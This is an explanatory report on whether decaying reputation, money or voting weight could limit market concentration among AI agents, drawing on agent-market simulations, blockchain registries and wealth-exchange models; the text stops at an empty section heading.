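# Decaying influence and reputation as a limit on the power of AI agents

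## What is decaying influence, and why consider it for AI agents?

Decaying influence means that money, reputation or voting weight shrinks over time unless its holder renews it. Some local currencies already charge a fee on unspent money, some rating systems give old reviews less weight, and some organisations take votes away from members who stop taking part. Researchers have more recently proposed such rules for AI agents, which are software systems built on an AI model that act on their own over many steps. The relevant agents here buy, sell and hold accounts. The aim is to stop a few of them from turning early success into permanent control of a market. The idea is largely untested on AI agents, so most of the evidence comes from human institutions.

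Suppose an agent translates contracts on an online marketplace, and two years ago its clients rated it 96 out of 100. Few clients have reviewed it since, but the marketplace still lists it first because of the old rating, so it keeps getting work. A rival that arrived last week and has a rating of 60 ranks far below it, even if the rival is now the better translator. If every rating instead halved every three months, the older agent's 96 would fall to 48 after three months, 24 after six, and less than 0.4 after two years. The newcomer would then be listed first, and the older agent would need new reviews to recover its place. The drawback is that the marketplace would lose accurate information if the older agent were still the better translator.

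An agent of this kind works for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Its influence is whatever lets it shape outcomes for others, and it comes in three kinds: money and other resources, reputation, and voting weight in whatever body sets the rules. Each can turn into another. A good reputation brings in paid work, and in some blockchain organisations money buys votes. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as a form of capital, because a better and longer record attracts more business and so more income later.

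### How decay works

The usual rule is exponential decay:

S(t) = S(0) × 2^(−t/h)

Here S(0) is the stock at the start, S(t) is what remains after time t, and h is the half-life, the time an unrenewed stock takes to fall by half. If an agent starts with 1,000 credits and the half-life is six months, then after 15 months (2.5 half-lives) it holds 1,000 × 2^(−2.5), or about 177 credits.

Renewal is the action that restores or maintains the stock. It may be new work, a vote or a fee. If the agent tops up its account every six months, it must add 500 credits each time to get back to 1,000. The choice of action matters a great deal because an agent with money can easily pay a fee, but it can do new work only if somebody hires it.

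Economists often write the same rule one step at a time. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, the depth of an agent's record in the next period equals (1 − ρ) times its present depth plus ρ times the latest signal of activity. If ρ is 0.1, an old signal loses a tenth of its weight each period, so its half-life is about 6.6 periods. The model keeps a separate number for how favourable the reviews are. If an idle agent has only reviews of 96 and the marketplace halves the weight of all of them, their weighted average is still 96, but there is less evidence behind it. To move the translator in the example down the list, the marketplace must either let the score fall or rank agents by score and depth together. Demand in the model depends on both, and an agent with a high score but no record gets no work.

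Other rules remove influence on a different schedule. The table follows 100 points whose holder takes no action.

| Rule | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 24 months | What the holder can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay, half-life of 6 months | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | Earn new points at any time |
| Linear decay to zero at 24 months | 75 | 50 | 25 | 0 | Earn new points, which start their own countdown |
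| Lapse after 9 months of inactivity | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Act once in every nine months |
| Fixed expiry at 24 months | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | Nothing |

A lapse rule removes influence from holders who have left but barely affects active ones, because a single small act preserves everything they have accumulated. Software can schedule these acts, which people sometimes forget. Fixed expiry sets an end date that the holder cannot postpone, as a strict term limit does. It is the harshest of these rules towards a holder who still deserves the position.

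### How to measure concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few holders have most of the total. The simplest measure is a top share. If four agents have 70, 10, 10 and 10 credits, the top quarter of the population, which is one agent, holds 70 per cent of the credits.

The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference between two holders' amounts, divided by twice the mean amount. The average is taken over every ordered pair of holders, including each holder paired with itself. In the example, the average difference is 22.5 and the mean is 25, so the coefficient is 22.5 / 50 = 0.45. Four equal agents would score 0, and a very large population in which one agent held everything would score close to 1.

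The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares, here 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. Four equal agents would score 0.25, and a monopoly scores 1.

The Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl index can disagree. Two agents with 50 credits each have a Gini coefficient of 0, which is perfect equality, and a Herfindahl index of 0.5, which most competition authorities would find alarming. If six agents with empty accounts join the original four, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.45 to 0.78 while the Herfindahl index stays at 0.52. This matters for AI agents because anyone can register thousands of them and leave them idle. The number of holders can also be misleading. If one principal secretly controls four accounts of 25 credits each, credits appear to be spread equally even though the principal holds them all. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a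 Gini coefficient of 0.733 for the ownership of agents registered on the Ethereum blockchain, but this figure describes digital wallets, and a wallet need not correspond to one owner.

### How AI agents hold influence today

*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) explains that current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, not as persons who can hold assets. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) adds that, in practice, a human behind every agent holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys.

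An AI agent can gain control of money more easily than legal ownership of it. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and a wallet on it is essentially a pair of cryptographic keys. Anyone can generate a pair without showing identification, and whoever has the private key can spend the wallet's funds. A principal who gives an agent the private key therefore gives it practical control of the funds, however the law classifies the arrangement.

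Agents have also gained a way to pay. Web servers have long had a standard reply, numbered 402, that means "Payment Required", but software had no agreed way to act on it. According to Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, sites on its network send more than a billion such replies a day to bots and crawlers. The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025, provides one. The server's reply states a price and how to pay it, the software sends a second request with the payment attached, and the server delivers the page or data. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 14 July 2026 that a body to govern x402 had begun work with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon Web Services. The protocol covers ordinary cards as well as stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such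 as the dollar. In April, Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) counted at least two competing standards.

For reputation the nearest equivalent is ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three public registries through which agents from different organisations could find and assess each other:

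- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a pointer to a file that describes its services.
- The reputation registry collects scores and comments from clients.
- The validation registry is for independent checks, for example by someone who runs the same job again.

The first two went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. By 13 May, Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registered agents across Ethereum and two other blockchains, and found no working deployment of the validation registry. The count greatly overstates the number of agents in business, because only 3 to 15 per cent of entries, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that listed at least one service.

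The reputation registry defined in Ethereum's *ERC-8004* has no decay. Its built-in summary returns the number of reviews and their average score. Users can filter the reviews by reviewer or tag but cannot weight them by age, so a review from the first day counts as much as one from this morning, as in the translator's marketplace. The specification leaves more elaborate scoring to outside services. These services could choose to discount old reviews without any change to the registry, since the ledger shows when each review arrived.

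Voting weight is the least developed of the three. Xu imagines organisations in which agents govern themselves through blockchain votes, and Chaffer proposes in *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (2025) that an agent's governance weight should fade when it stops contributing.

### Why software might lack natural decay

The case for making AI agents' power decay starts from the claim that human power already decays on its own. People tire, retire and die, and they pass on only part of what they had to their heirs. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, calls death "a natural brake" on the persistence of values and power structures. He argues that digital minds would not age and could copy themselves exactly onto new hardware, so the same holder with the same aims could stay in place indefinitely. He is writing about political power after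 AI has matched human abilities in general, so applying his argument to market share extends it. Gibson (2023), in *Synthesizing Methuselah*, takes a similar view of ageing, provided that the system has adequate resources.

That condition is real, because agents have running costs. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of design fiction written as a technical standard from 2035, describes an agent on a blockchain that freezes when its money runs out and starts again whenever anyone refills its wallet, even decades later. This kind of bankruptcy is only a pause, and it affects only failing agents, never rich ones.

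Liu (2026), in *Time Without Death*, compared a simulated population of learning agents with three sets of human genealogies to measure how closely a successor's status follows its predecessor's. A correlation of 1 means that status passes on in full. The correlation was about 0.39 among European nobles, whose titles go by blood. Among Chinese elites, it fell from about 0.55 under the Tang dynasty to 0.08 under the Qing, by which time examinations decided much more. It was about 1.0 in the simulation, where each dying agent's skill was copied to its successor. That result follows almost directly from the design, since Liu specified that copying loses nothing, and status there meant skill, with no money involved. The human figures are more informative. They show that even hereditary aristocracies lose a good deal of status at each succession, a loss that software agents can avoid through copying.

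Fatigue and retirement affect how quickly influence builds up. Xu points out that people need sleep and can attend to only one complex task at a time, while a machine can run without a break and handle thousands of tasks in parallel. An agent can also reinvest all its earnings because it has no household to support and no retirement to fund, although its principal may withdraw the profits. Funds that grow by 5 per cent a month double in a little over 14 months. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, write that agents will differ in ability, budget and computing power, and that a small advantage in each deal may add up quickly when agents deal far more often than people can. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that successful AI-run companies will accumulate resources, perhaps to the point of "rampant inequality", but notes that governments could tax those resources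 and that humans would still have the vote.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts the worry altogether. His review of an earlier book by MacAskill, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* in Overcoming Bias, argues that immortality is far from enough for a takeover. He finds it easy to imagine a world of many competing immortals, which is how biologists long thought of bacteria. He adds that firms, cities and nations change a great deal even though they have no natural lifespan, and that software "consistently rots".

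Hanson argues against the idea of a single power that rules forever with fixed values, which is a much stronger claim than that a few agents might come to dominate a market. Many immortal agents could compete while three of them took most of the trade. His point about firms does apply to agents. A company can already outlive its founders and reinvest its profits for a century, so the absence of death is nothing new in markets. Agents would add exact copying and work without rest. His point about rot applies less well. An agent whose model falls behind will lose customers without any decay rule, but its principal can connect a newer model to the same wallet and registry entry, keeping the balance and the old reviews. Researchers have only recently begun to collect evidence on whether competition between agents leaves a few of them with most of the trade.

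## Do markets of AI agents concentrate?

Experiments suggest that markets of AI agents do concentrate, but by very different amounts. In a simulated freight market, up to 76 per cent of buyers chose the same seller on the first day. In a simulated retail market, the Gini coefficient tripled within six rounds, but it started very low and no retailer came close to a monopoly. Most of the evidence comes from short simulations, and none compared the same market with and without a decay rule.

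Whether decay could help depends on why a market concentrates. There are three main sources of concentration:

- Shared preferences: many agents run on the same model, or on models with similar training, so they tend to pick the same option from the same list.
- Accumulated advantage: past success leaves an agent with money or a reputation, which helps it win again even if a rival is now just as good.
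- Quality: some agents do better work or offer lower prices.

Decay can act only on accumulated advantage, because shared preferences and quality do not depend on a stock of money, reputation or votes.

### Shared preferences

The best evidence on shared preferences comes from a simulation of the freight market. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated 50 shippers and 20 trucking companies (carriers) for 30 days. The shippers were AI agents that ran on small commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash), and the carriers were simple programs. Each day, every shipper had one load to send and ranked three carriers from a list that showed their prices, ratings and sizes. The load went to the highest-ranked of the three that still had room. Carriers that turned loads away raised their prices the next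 day.

On the first day, between 14 and 38 of the 50 shippers put the same carrier first, depending on the run and on what the list showed. In the standard version, the three most popular carriers received 79 per cent of first choices on average. The shippers could not have copied each other, because they did not see each other's choices and nobody had shipped anything yet.

The carriers' reputations do not explain the concentration either. Some carriers began with up to 180 simulated reviews and others with none, but the shippers still favoured the same carrier when the researchers showed them each carrier's true reliability instead of its reviews. So did shippers that ran on the other two companies' models. In the market that Ezaki and colleagues describe in most detail, the favourite was the cheapest of the established carriers with high reliability. Choosing it was sensible for any one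 shipper, but not when dozens did so at once, because a carrier could take only a few loads a day.

The pile-up then shrank as shippers whose favourite was full turned to other carriers and the favourite's price rose to the simulation's maximum. In one run, the favourite's share of first choices fell from 74 per cent to about 12 per cent. By the end of the month, the top three carriers' share, with older choices given less weight, had settled at about 0.42, compared with 0.18 when shippers chose at random. The correction raised the average price shippers paid from 0.53 to 0.96 in the simulation's units.

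The platform's design made a large difference:

- Showing more candidates raised the top three's average share from 0.26 with short lists to 0.43 with all 20 carriers. Longer lists put the favourite in front of more shippers. The effect depended on the model. Shippers on Gemini reached 0.51, while those on Claude stayed between 0.25 and 0.31 whatever the length of the list.
- Showing how much room each carrier had left that day lowered the share from 0.46 to 0.29, a fall of 0.17. (The paper's discussion puts the fall at 0.15.) It also doubled the shippers' average gain from a shipment.
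- Mixing the three companies' models among the shippers had no clear effect, which makes sense if all three models have the same favourite.

All 50 shippers used the same prompt template, so Ezaki and colleagues treat the first-day result as an upper bound. Real companies would give their agents different instructions and tools. The carriers were not AI agents, so the study shows how AI buyers can make a seller dominant, whatever kind of seller it is.

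Shopping agents show a similar pattern. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), purchases in some product categories went mostly to a few items, and the agents never chose staplers from two of the brands on offer. When the researchers switched from a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to the official release, market shares shifted substantially, and the agent went from favouring products in the bottom row of the page to favouring those in the top row. A seller could therefore suddenly lose its position when a model is updated, even if its record and work have not changed.

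*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) suggests that demand from AI agents may be more uniform than human demand, partly because the leading models have similar training data and designs. It adds that researchers have hardly studied how this affects whole markets.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated an earlier laboratory market experiment with GPT-5.1 in every role instead of people. Each market had four sellers and four buyers and ran for 16 rounds. Sellers diagnosed a problem and sold a repair, and buyers could not tell whether they had needed the repair they paid for. Trade was much more concentrated among a few sellers than it had been with people. The AI buyers looked mainly at price, so a likely reason is that identical buyers all went to the cheapest seller.

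Agents can also share a preference for whoever replies first. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built markets of up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents in *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft-led project. They tested models including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some small open models. To test for position bias, they listed three identical businesses in different orders. The three leading models chose each position about equally often, but Qwen3-4B, a small open model, picked the business listed third 57 per cent of the time for restaurants and 67 per cent for building contractors.

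The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Every model favoured the first offer it received, accepting it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest preference for first offers, accepting 60 per cent of them and 13 per cent of third offers.

Businesses in this market did not build up a reputation, and agents did not learn from earlier purchases, so the results do not show concentration growing over time. But they suggest that a business with the fastest agent could win most of the trade day after day without a better record, price or product. A rule that gave old reviews less weight would not change this.

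### Accumulated advantage and quality

Money is the simplest form of accumulated advantage, since an agent that has earned more can buy more. *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 retailer agents, each on a different model released in 2024 or 2025. Each agent began with 22,500 units of simulated money. In each of six rounds, the agents bid for a limited supply of goods, then set their prices and wrote slogans to attract buyers. The buyers did not remember earlier purchases, so reputation played no part. The researchers repeated the contest ten times.

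The Gini coefficient for wealth rose from 0.07 to 0.21, and the top four retailers' share rose from 23 to 33 per cent. The Herfindahl index stayed between about 0.08 and 0.10; 20 equal retailers would score 0.05. Retailers often changed places in the ranking, so early leaders were not secure. But only about 40 per cent were active by the end.

These figures look mild partly because the contest was short. After six rounds, nearly four fifths of the agents' combined wealth was still the money they started with. Their profits were much less equal. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 36,589 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 26,104, while the median retailer made about 1,650. The four most profitable models earned about 73 per cent of all profit. In a longer contest, wealth could have become far more concentrated.

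Zheng and colleagues explain the gap partly by accumulated advantage. Agents that sold goods early had money for later bids, while those that failed early had little income. Skill mattered too, since one model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, never placed a valid bid and earned nothing. Because every model started with the same amount and kept what it earned, the experiment does not show how much of the leaders' success came from money and how much from skill. Swapping the balances of a leader and a weaker agent halfway through would be one way to find out.

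Reputation raises the same problem, because a good record can both cause success and reflect good work. In *When Agent Markets Arrive*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) set up a labour market of 25 agents using models from the DeepSeek, GLM, GPT, Gemini and Claude families. Over 24 rounds, the agents hired each other for tasks such as coding and looking up data. After seeing the work, the hiring agent paid between half and all of the agreed price, and the payment was added to both agents' public records.

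On average, these agents became 3.2 times as wealthy as agents that did all their own tasks. Wealth was also more equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.33 compared with 0.42. Contracts were less evenly spread, at 0.39 compared with 0.28, because a few strong agents won much of the work. But about a third of the agents in the poorest quarter after six rounds had climbed out of it by the end.

Agents with better records ended up richer, with a correlation of 0.44. Much of this may reflect better work, since work quality explained 55 per cent of the variation in payment. Advantage may also accumulate, if a poor record leads to poor pay, which then makes the record worse. In 14 per cent of cases where the work was adequate, the hiring agent cut the payment, and the agents whose pay was cut had slightly worse records than those paid fairly.

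Every six rounds of the experiment, the poorest agent left the market and the richest agent produced a successor. The successor had its parent's model and skills but no reputation, and it received only the departing agent's remaining money. This reset resembles decay, but it put only the newcomer at a disadvantage, because the parent kept all its own money and its whole record. A decay rule would take the most from whoever has accumulated the most.

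Liu and colleagues did not compare this rule with one that let successors inherit a reputation, so the effect of the reset is unknown. They also tried faster turnover, replacing three agents every three rounds. Every outcome they tested got worse, but they ran this version only once.

Ezaki and colleagues tested reputation more directly in the freight study by running the market with live ratings, with ratings frozen at their first-day values, and with true reliability in place of ratings. If growing reputations had caused the concentration, freezing or removing them should have reduced it. The top three carriers' share was 0.46 with live ratings, 0.43 with frozen ratings and 0.46 with true reliability. These differences are small enough to be chance, but the test could have missed an effect of less than about 0.1. Reliability also made no difference to whether a load arrived, so shippers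 lost nothing if they ignored the ratings.

Newcomers did surprisingly well in that market. One carrier had a true reliability of 0.90 but began with a rating of 0.25, based on four reviews. It carried 81 loads during the month, largely because the popular carriers were full or had become expensive, and ended with a rating of 0.84. Newcomers might not get the same chance in a market for digital work, because an AI agent that can handle thousands of tasks in parallel may never need to turn a customer away.

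### Evidence from a live platform

AITRAP is a public platform, opened in October 2026, where AI agents earn credits by writing pieces of reasoning that build on each other's work. It is closer to a contest than to an ordinary market, but the agents compete for rewards under rules that the operator can change. Lei and Lei (2026), in *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, followed 22 agents there for nine days, each running on a different model.

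On 19 October, the top four agents had 97.2 per cent of the total activity score. By 25 October their share had fallen to 49.4 per cent, or 56.7 per cent if some accounts belong to the same participant. The top ten still had at least 92 per cent. Their share on 19 October is not on record, but it must have been at least 97.2 per cent because the top ten include the top four. Activity had therefore spread from four agents to about ten, and the other 12 still had very little.

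The cause of the change cannot be determined. On 19 October the platform introduced a milder tax on daily earnings. Two days later it raised the rewards for some kinds of contribution and changed how some agents chose their next action. None of these measures was a decay rule. The first author created and runs the platform. The archived data omit both days used for the top-four figures.

The platform is a good example of accumulated advantage. An agent's score depends heavily on how often others build on its work, so an old contribution can keep raising the score as long as others extend it. One agent had a score of 7,782 from eight pieces, while another had 178 from 3,533 pieces. The tax fell mainly on agents that wrote new pieces, and Lei and Lei suggest this may be why the top ten kept their position. Decay could target this kind of lead, for example by making old contributions count for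 less each week. But if the eight pieces were much better than the 3,533, the rule would also reduce the reward for good work.

### What decay could change

A simple example shows why the source of a lead matters. Suppose the AI buyers in a marketplace for translators score each translator on three things: how much its listing appeals to the buyer's model, how good its work is now, and its past record. Only the points for its record decay. In each row of the table, an established translator leads a newcomer by 40 points for a different reason, and neither gets any new reviews for two half-lives.

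| Source of the lead | Established translator (appeal + quality + record) | Newcomer (appeal + quality + record) | Lead now | Lead after two half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared preferences | 60 + 30 + 0 | 20 + 30 + 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Accumulated advantage | 20 + 30 + 40 | 20 + 30 + 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Quality | 20 + 70 + 0 | 20 + 30 + 0 | 40 | 40 |

The same reasoning applies to money. A charge on balances in Market-Bench would have left the early winners with less to spend on later bids, but it would not have made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse at bidding or enabled the weakest model to place a valid bid.

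The sources of concentration reinforce each other. If most models happen to prefer one seller, it gets more work, which brings it money and reviews. Decay would reduce the weight of its old reviews, but it would keep earning new ones as long as the models preferred it. Its rivals would get less work and so have fewer chances to renew their own records. Decay would help most where a seller got ahead by luck or by arriving early, and buyers now have no reason to choose it except its old reputation.

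Shared preferences need a different remedy. Shorter lists and information about capacity worked in the freight simulation. A marketplace could also collect offers until a deadline and show them all together, so that answering first would not matter. But more information does not always help. When Liu and colleagues let agents see each other's model family, trade between families fell from 86 to 67 per cent of all trade. In a real market, this could favour agents that run on the most common model.

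A lead based on quality may not need a remedy, because buyers benefit from choosing the better agent. The lead becomes a problem if the leader can use its position to keep better rivals out, and by then the leader also has an accumulated advantage.

Of these experiments, the freight study came closest to testing decay, in a side comparison. Ezaki and colleagues replaced the AI shippers with simple programs that were more likely to choose a carrier the more often shippers had used it before. Each past match lost 5 per cent of its weight per day, which gives a half-life of about 13.5 days. The programs' choices stayed almost as evenly spread as random ones. But the researchers did not run the same programs without decay, so the result does not show whether decay was the reason.

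## Does decay reduce concentration in theory?

In theory, decay does not reduce concentration by itself. If every agent loses the same percentage of its money, each agent's share of the total stays the same. Shares become more equal when new influence reaches agents regardless of how much they already have. For money, a platform can redistribute what decay removes to all participants. For reputation, the equivalent is exploration, which is the demand that buyers assign without regard to reputation. If exploration is scarce, reputations that fade quickly can make a market more concentrated than reputations that fade slowly.

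Worked examples with no named source are this report's own calculations. The published models describe people, ants, voters and networks, so applying them to AI agents is an inference.

### Equal decay leaves shares unchanged

Suppose two trading agents each start with 1,000 credits and reinvest everything they earn. One earns 10 per cent a year and the other 5 per cent. Each year the platform also takes a fraction d of every balance and destroys it. With continuous compounding, an agent with return r has 1,000 × e^((r − d)t) credits after t years. The ratio of the two balances is:

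W₁/W₂ = e^((0.10 − d)t) / e^((0.05 − d)t) = e^(0.05t)

The decay rate cancels out. After 50 years the ratio is e^2.5, or about 12, whatever the value of d. (If returns compound once a year, it is about 10.)

| Decay per year | Stronger agent after 50 years | Weaker agent after 50 years | Stronger agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 148,413 | 12,182 | 92% |
| 5% | 12,182 | 1,000 | 92% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 82 | 92% |

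Decay does shrink the agents' balances, which helps newcomers who bring money from outside. If a third agent arrives in year 50 with 1,000 credits, it has 0.6 per cent of the total without decay and 48 per cent with decay of 10 per cent a year. The two original agents are still as unequal as before. A charge whose rate rises with the balance would narrow the gap, but an agent could avoid the higher rate by splitting its holdings across several accounts.

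The same result holds for a large population with random returns. Bouchaud and Mézard, in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, let each agent's wealth grow or shrink at random through investment, while trade pulls everyone towards the average at a rate J. The largest fortunes then follow a Pareto law: the number of agents with more than W falls in proportion to W^(−μ). A higher μ means fewer very large fortunes. Suppose the state takes a fraction φ of all wealth each year and pays a fraction f of the proceeds back in equal parts. If there is no income tax, their formula reduces to:

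μ = 1 + (J + φf)/σ²

Here σ measures how widely returns vary. If the state pays nothing back, f is 0 and the charge has no effect on μ.

Bouchaud and Mézard show that a wealth charge without redistribution can make wealth less equal when the state also redistributes part of an income tax. This is probably because the wealth charge slows growth, which leaves less income to tax and share out.

### Redistribution limits the lead

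Now suppose the platform pays the charge back to the two agents in equal parts. Let x be the stronger agent's share and g the gap between the two returns. The stronger agent's wealth grows faster than the total by g(1 − x), so its share rises by g·x(1 − x). Decay takes d·x from that share and returns d/2. Together these give:

dx/dt = g·x(1 − x) − d(x − 1/2)

The share stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at:

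x = [(g − d) + √(g² + d²)] / 2g

The lead is easier to limit with more agents, because most of the money goes back to rivals. If one of N agents earns g more than the others, which are identical, 1/N replaces 1/2 in the first equation. The table uses a gap of 5 per cent a year.

| Redistributed decay per year | Stronger agent's long-run share, 2 agents | Stronger agent's long-run share, 100 agents | Growth of total wealth, 2 agents |
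|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10.0% |
| 1% | 91% | 80% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 71% | 10% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 62% | 2% | 8.1% |

In a very large population, the stronger agent's share settles at 1 − d/g if the decay rate d is less than the gap in returns g, and becomes negligible if d is greater. To prevent concentration, the platform would therefore need to charge at least as much as the best agent's advantage, which could be a lot. In the simulated retail contest of 20 models, the most profitable retailer's wealth grew by about 16 per cent per round, and the median retailer's by about 1 per cent. If that gap persisted, a redistributed charge of less than 15 per cent per round would still leave the leader with a substantial share.

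The last column shows that redistribution slows the growth of total wealth, because it moves money from an agent that invests well to one that invests less well.

A physics model of trade leads to the same formula. In the yard-sale model, two agents meet at random, stake a fraction of the poorer one's wealth, and toss a fair coin. Over time one agent ends up with everything, even though skill plays no part. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2015) explains that the stake is always a smaller part of the richer agent's wealth, so the richer agent can survive a longer run of losses. A flat wealth tax, with the revenue shared equally, prevents this.

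Boghosian and colleagues then tilted the coin towards the richer agent, by an amount that grew with the difference in wealth. When this advantage ζ was smaller than the tax rate τ, no single agent kept a large share. When it was larger, one agent held 1 − τ/ζ of all wealth, or half if the advantage was twice the tax rate. Simulations with 64 to 512 agents came closer to this formula as the number of agents rose. *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, a 2016 follow-up, describes the growth of that agent's share with a logistic equation, which gives the same kind of curve as the term g·x(1 − x).

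Raising the tax has diminishing returns. In the version with a fair coin, lowering the Gini coefficient from 0.5 to 0.25 takes about 6.4 times as much tax per transaction, and lowering it again to 0.1 takes another 6.4-fold increase.

Much less redistribution is enough when luck alone causes the inequality. Bouchaud (2015), in *On growth-optimal tax rates and the issue of wealth inequalities*, gives every private investor the same average return and finds that differences in luck still produce great inequality. His approximation for the Gini coefficient under a redistributed wealth tax φ is:

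G ≈ v / (4(J + φ) + v)

Here v is the part of the variance in yearly returns that is specific to each investor, and his illustrative figures give v = 0.008. If J is 0.2 per cent a year, the Gini coefficient is 0.5 without the tax and 0.14 with a tax of 1 per cent. With a skill gap of 5 per cent between two agents, the same tax left the stronger one with 91 per cent of the wealth. A modest tax can therefore remove most of the inequality that comes from luck while leaving skilled agents well ahead.

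Redistribution can also speed up growth when returns depend heavily on luck. Bouchaud's tax pays for public investment, and he finds that a positive tax rate can maximise growth even if private investors do better on average. Spreading money over more projects gives the economy a stake in more of the rare successes. If private investors do far better, however, the best rate for growth is zero.

*Universality of Top Rank Statistics for Brownian Reshuffling* (2024) notes that, in the same family of models, the richest agents lose most from redistribution in relative terms. But the change may be slow. Bouchaud expects an economy with rates of a few per cent a year to take several decades to settle. An economy of agents that trade and pay charges by the hour would settle much sooner. Equal payments also require the platform to know how many separate participants it has, because a principal with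 50 accounts would collect 50 payments.

### Steady earnings wear away a head start

Reputation points need not grow in proportion to what an agent already has. Suppose an agent earns a points a month whatever its current score, and loses a fraction d of its score each month:

dS/dt = a − d·S

The score settles at S = a/d, where gains equal losses. This value does not depend on the starting score, so a head start eventually disappears.

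Suppose an established translator has 1,000 points, a newcomer has none, and both earn 10 points a month. With a half-life of six months, both scores approach 87. The table shows the established translator's share of their combined points.

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | 100% | 90% | 84% | 76% |
| Half-life of 6 months | 100% | 83% | 64% | 51% |

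Even without decay, the share drifts towards 50 per cent because the original 1,000 points become a smaller part of a growing total. But it would take 100 years to reach 52 per cent that way, and with decay it falls below that level in four.

Decay does not reduce the share of points that an agent eventually holds because it is busier than others. If one translator earns 30 points a month and the other 10, their scores settle at 260 and 87, and the busier one has 75 per cent. The half-life affects how soon they reach these shares, but not how large the shares are. This seriously limits what decay can do about AI agents that work in parallel. If one agent completes 1,000 jobs for every one that its rival completes, it will end up with 99.9 per cent of the points at any decay rate, unless the rule caps how many points one holder can earn.

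### When reputation wins the work that builds reputation

In practice, each job adds to the record that helps an agent win the next one, so the agent can renew its reputation because it already has one.

The standard model of this feedback is the Pólya urn. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The balls can represent reviews of two equally good agents, with buyers choosing in proportion to the number of reviews. Over time, red's share settles at a random value, with every value between 0 and 100 per cent equally likely. There is a 50 per cent chance that one agent ends up with more than three quarters of the reviews, and a 20 per cent chance that one ends up with more than nine tenths.

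Exploration hardly helps if the record is permanent. Suppose buyers assign 5 per cent of jobs by tossing a coin. The expected gap between the agents then shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.05), where n is the number of jobs so far. To halve the gap, n must grow by a factor of 2^20, or about a million.

Now let the record fade. Let x be one agent's share of the combined record, and let each new job have weight k, so that everything earlier has weight 1 − k. Buyers assign a fraction e of jobs by coin toss and the rest in proportion to the record. The agent's chance of getting the next job is therefore (1 − e)x + e/2. Two things happen with each job:

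- On average, x moves towards one half by k·e·(x − 1/2).
- Chance pushes x up or down, with a variance of about k²·x(1 − x).

The balance between these two effects depends on e/k. When both e and k are small, the long-run share approximately follows a Beta(e/k, e/k) distribution, whose density is proportional to [x(1 − x)]^(e/k − 1). The most likely share is one half if e is larger than k, but close to 0 or 100 per cent if e is smaller. The next table keeps exploration at 5 per cent. Its last column extends the calculation to 100 equally good agents, for whom perfect equality would give a Herfindahl index of 0.01.

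| Weight of each new job (k) | Half-life of the record | Leader's average share, 2 agents | Time with one agent above 90%, 2 agents | Average Herfindahl index, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 jobs | 62% | 0.2% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 14 jobs | 75% | 20% | 0.34 |
| 10% | 7 jobs | 82% | 41% | 0.51 |

Faster forgetting makes the market more concentrated because it shortens each agent's record to only a few jobs. One lucky streak can fill a record that short, and the lucky agent then receives nearly all new work. The same streak makes little difference in a longer record.

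But leaders are also replaced sooner when forgetting is faster. An expected lead halves after about 1,390 jobs when k is 1 per cent, and after about 140 when k is 10 per cent. Concentration can therefore rise while entrenchment falls. Entrenchment is a holder's ability to keep power because it already has it, whatever its present merit. A series of brief monopolies has high concentration but low entrenchment. This may be acceptable if the danger is a permanent ruler, but not if an agent could do serious damage during a short period of dominance.

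Renewal also makes leads last much longer than the stated half-life. In this model, a lead takes 1/e half-lives to halve, where e is the exploration rate, so with 5 per cent exploration it takes 20 half-lives. If a marketplace halves the weight of old reviews every three months, a lucky lead will take five years to halve, because the leader keeps winning new reviews. With no exploration, the expected lead never shrinks.

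The number of jobs also matters, because platforms usually set half-lives in days or months. A three-month half-life gives k = 1 per cent in a market with 69 jobs per quarter, and k = 10 per cent in a niche with about seven. The same half-life could therefore produce balance in the busy market and spells of near-monopoly in the niche.

### How published models compare

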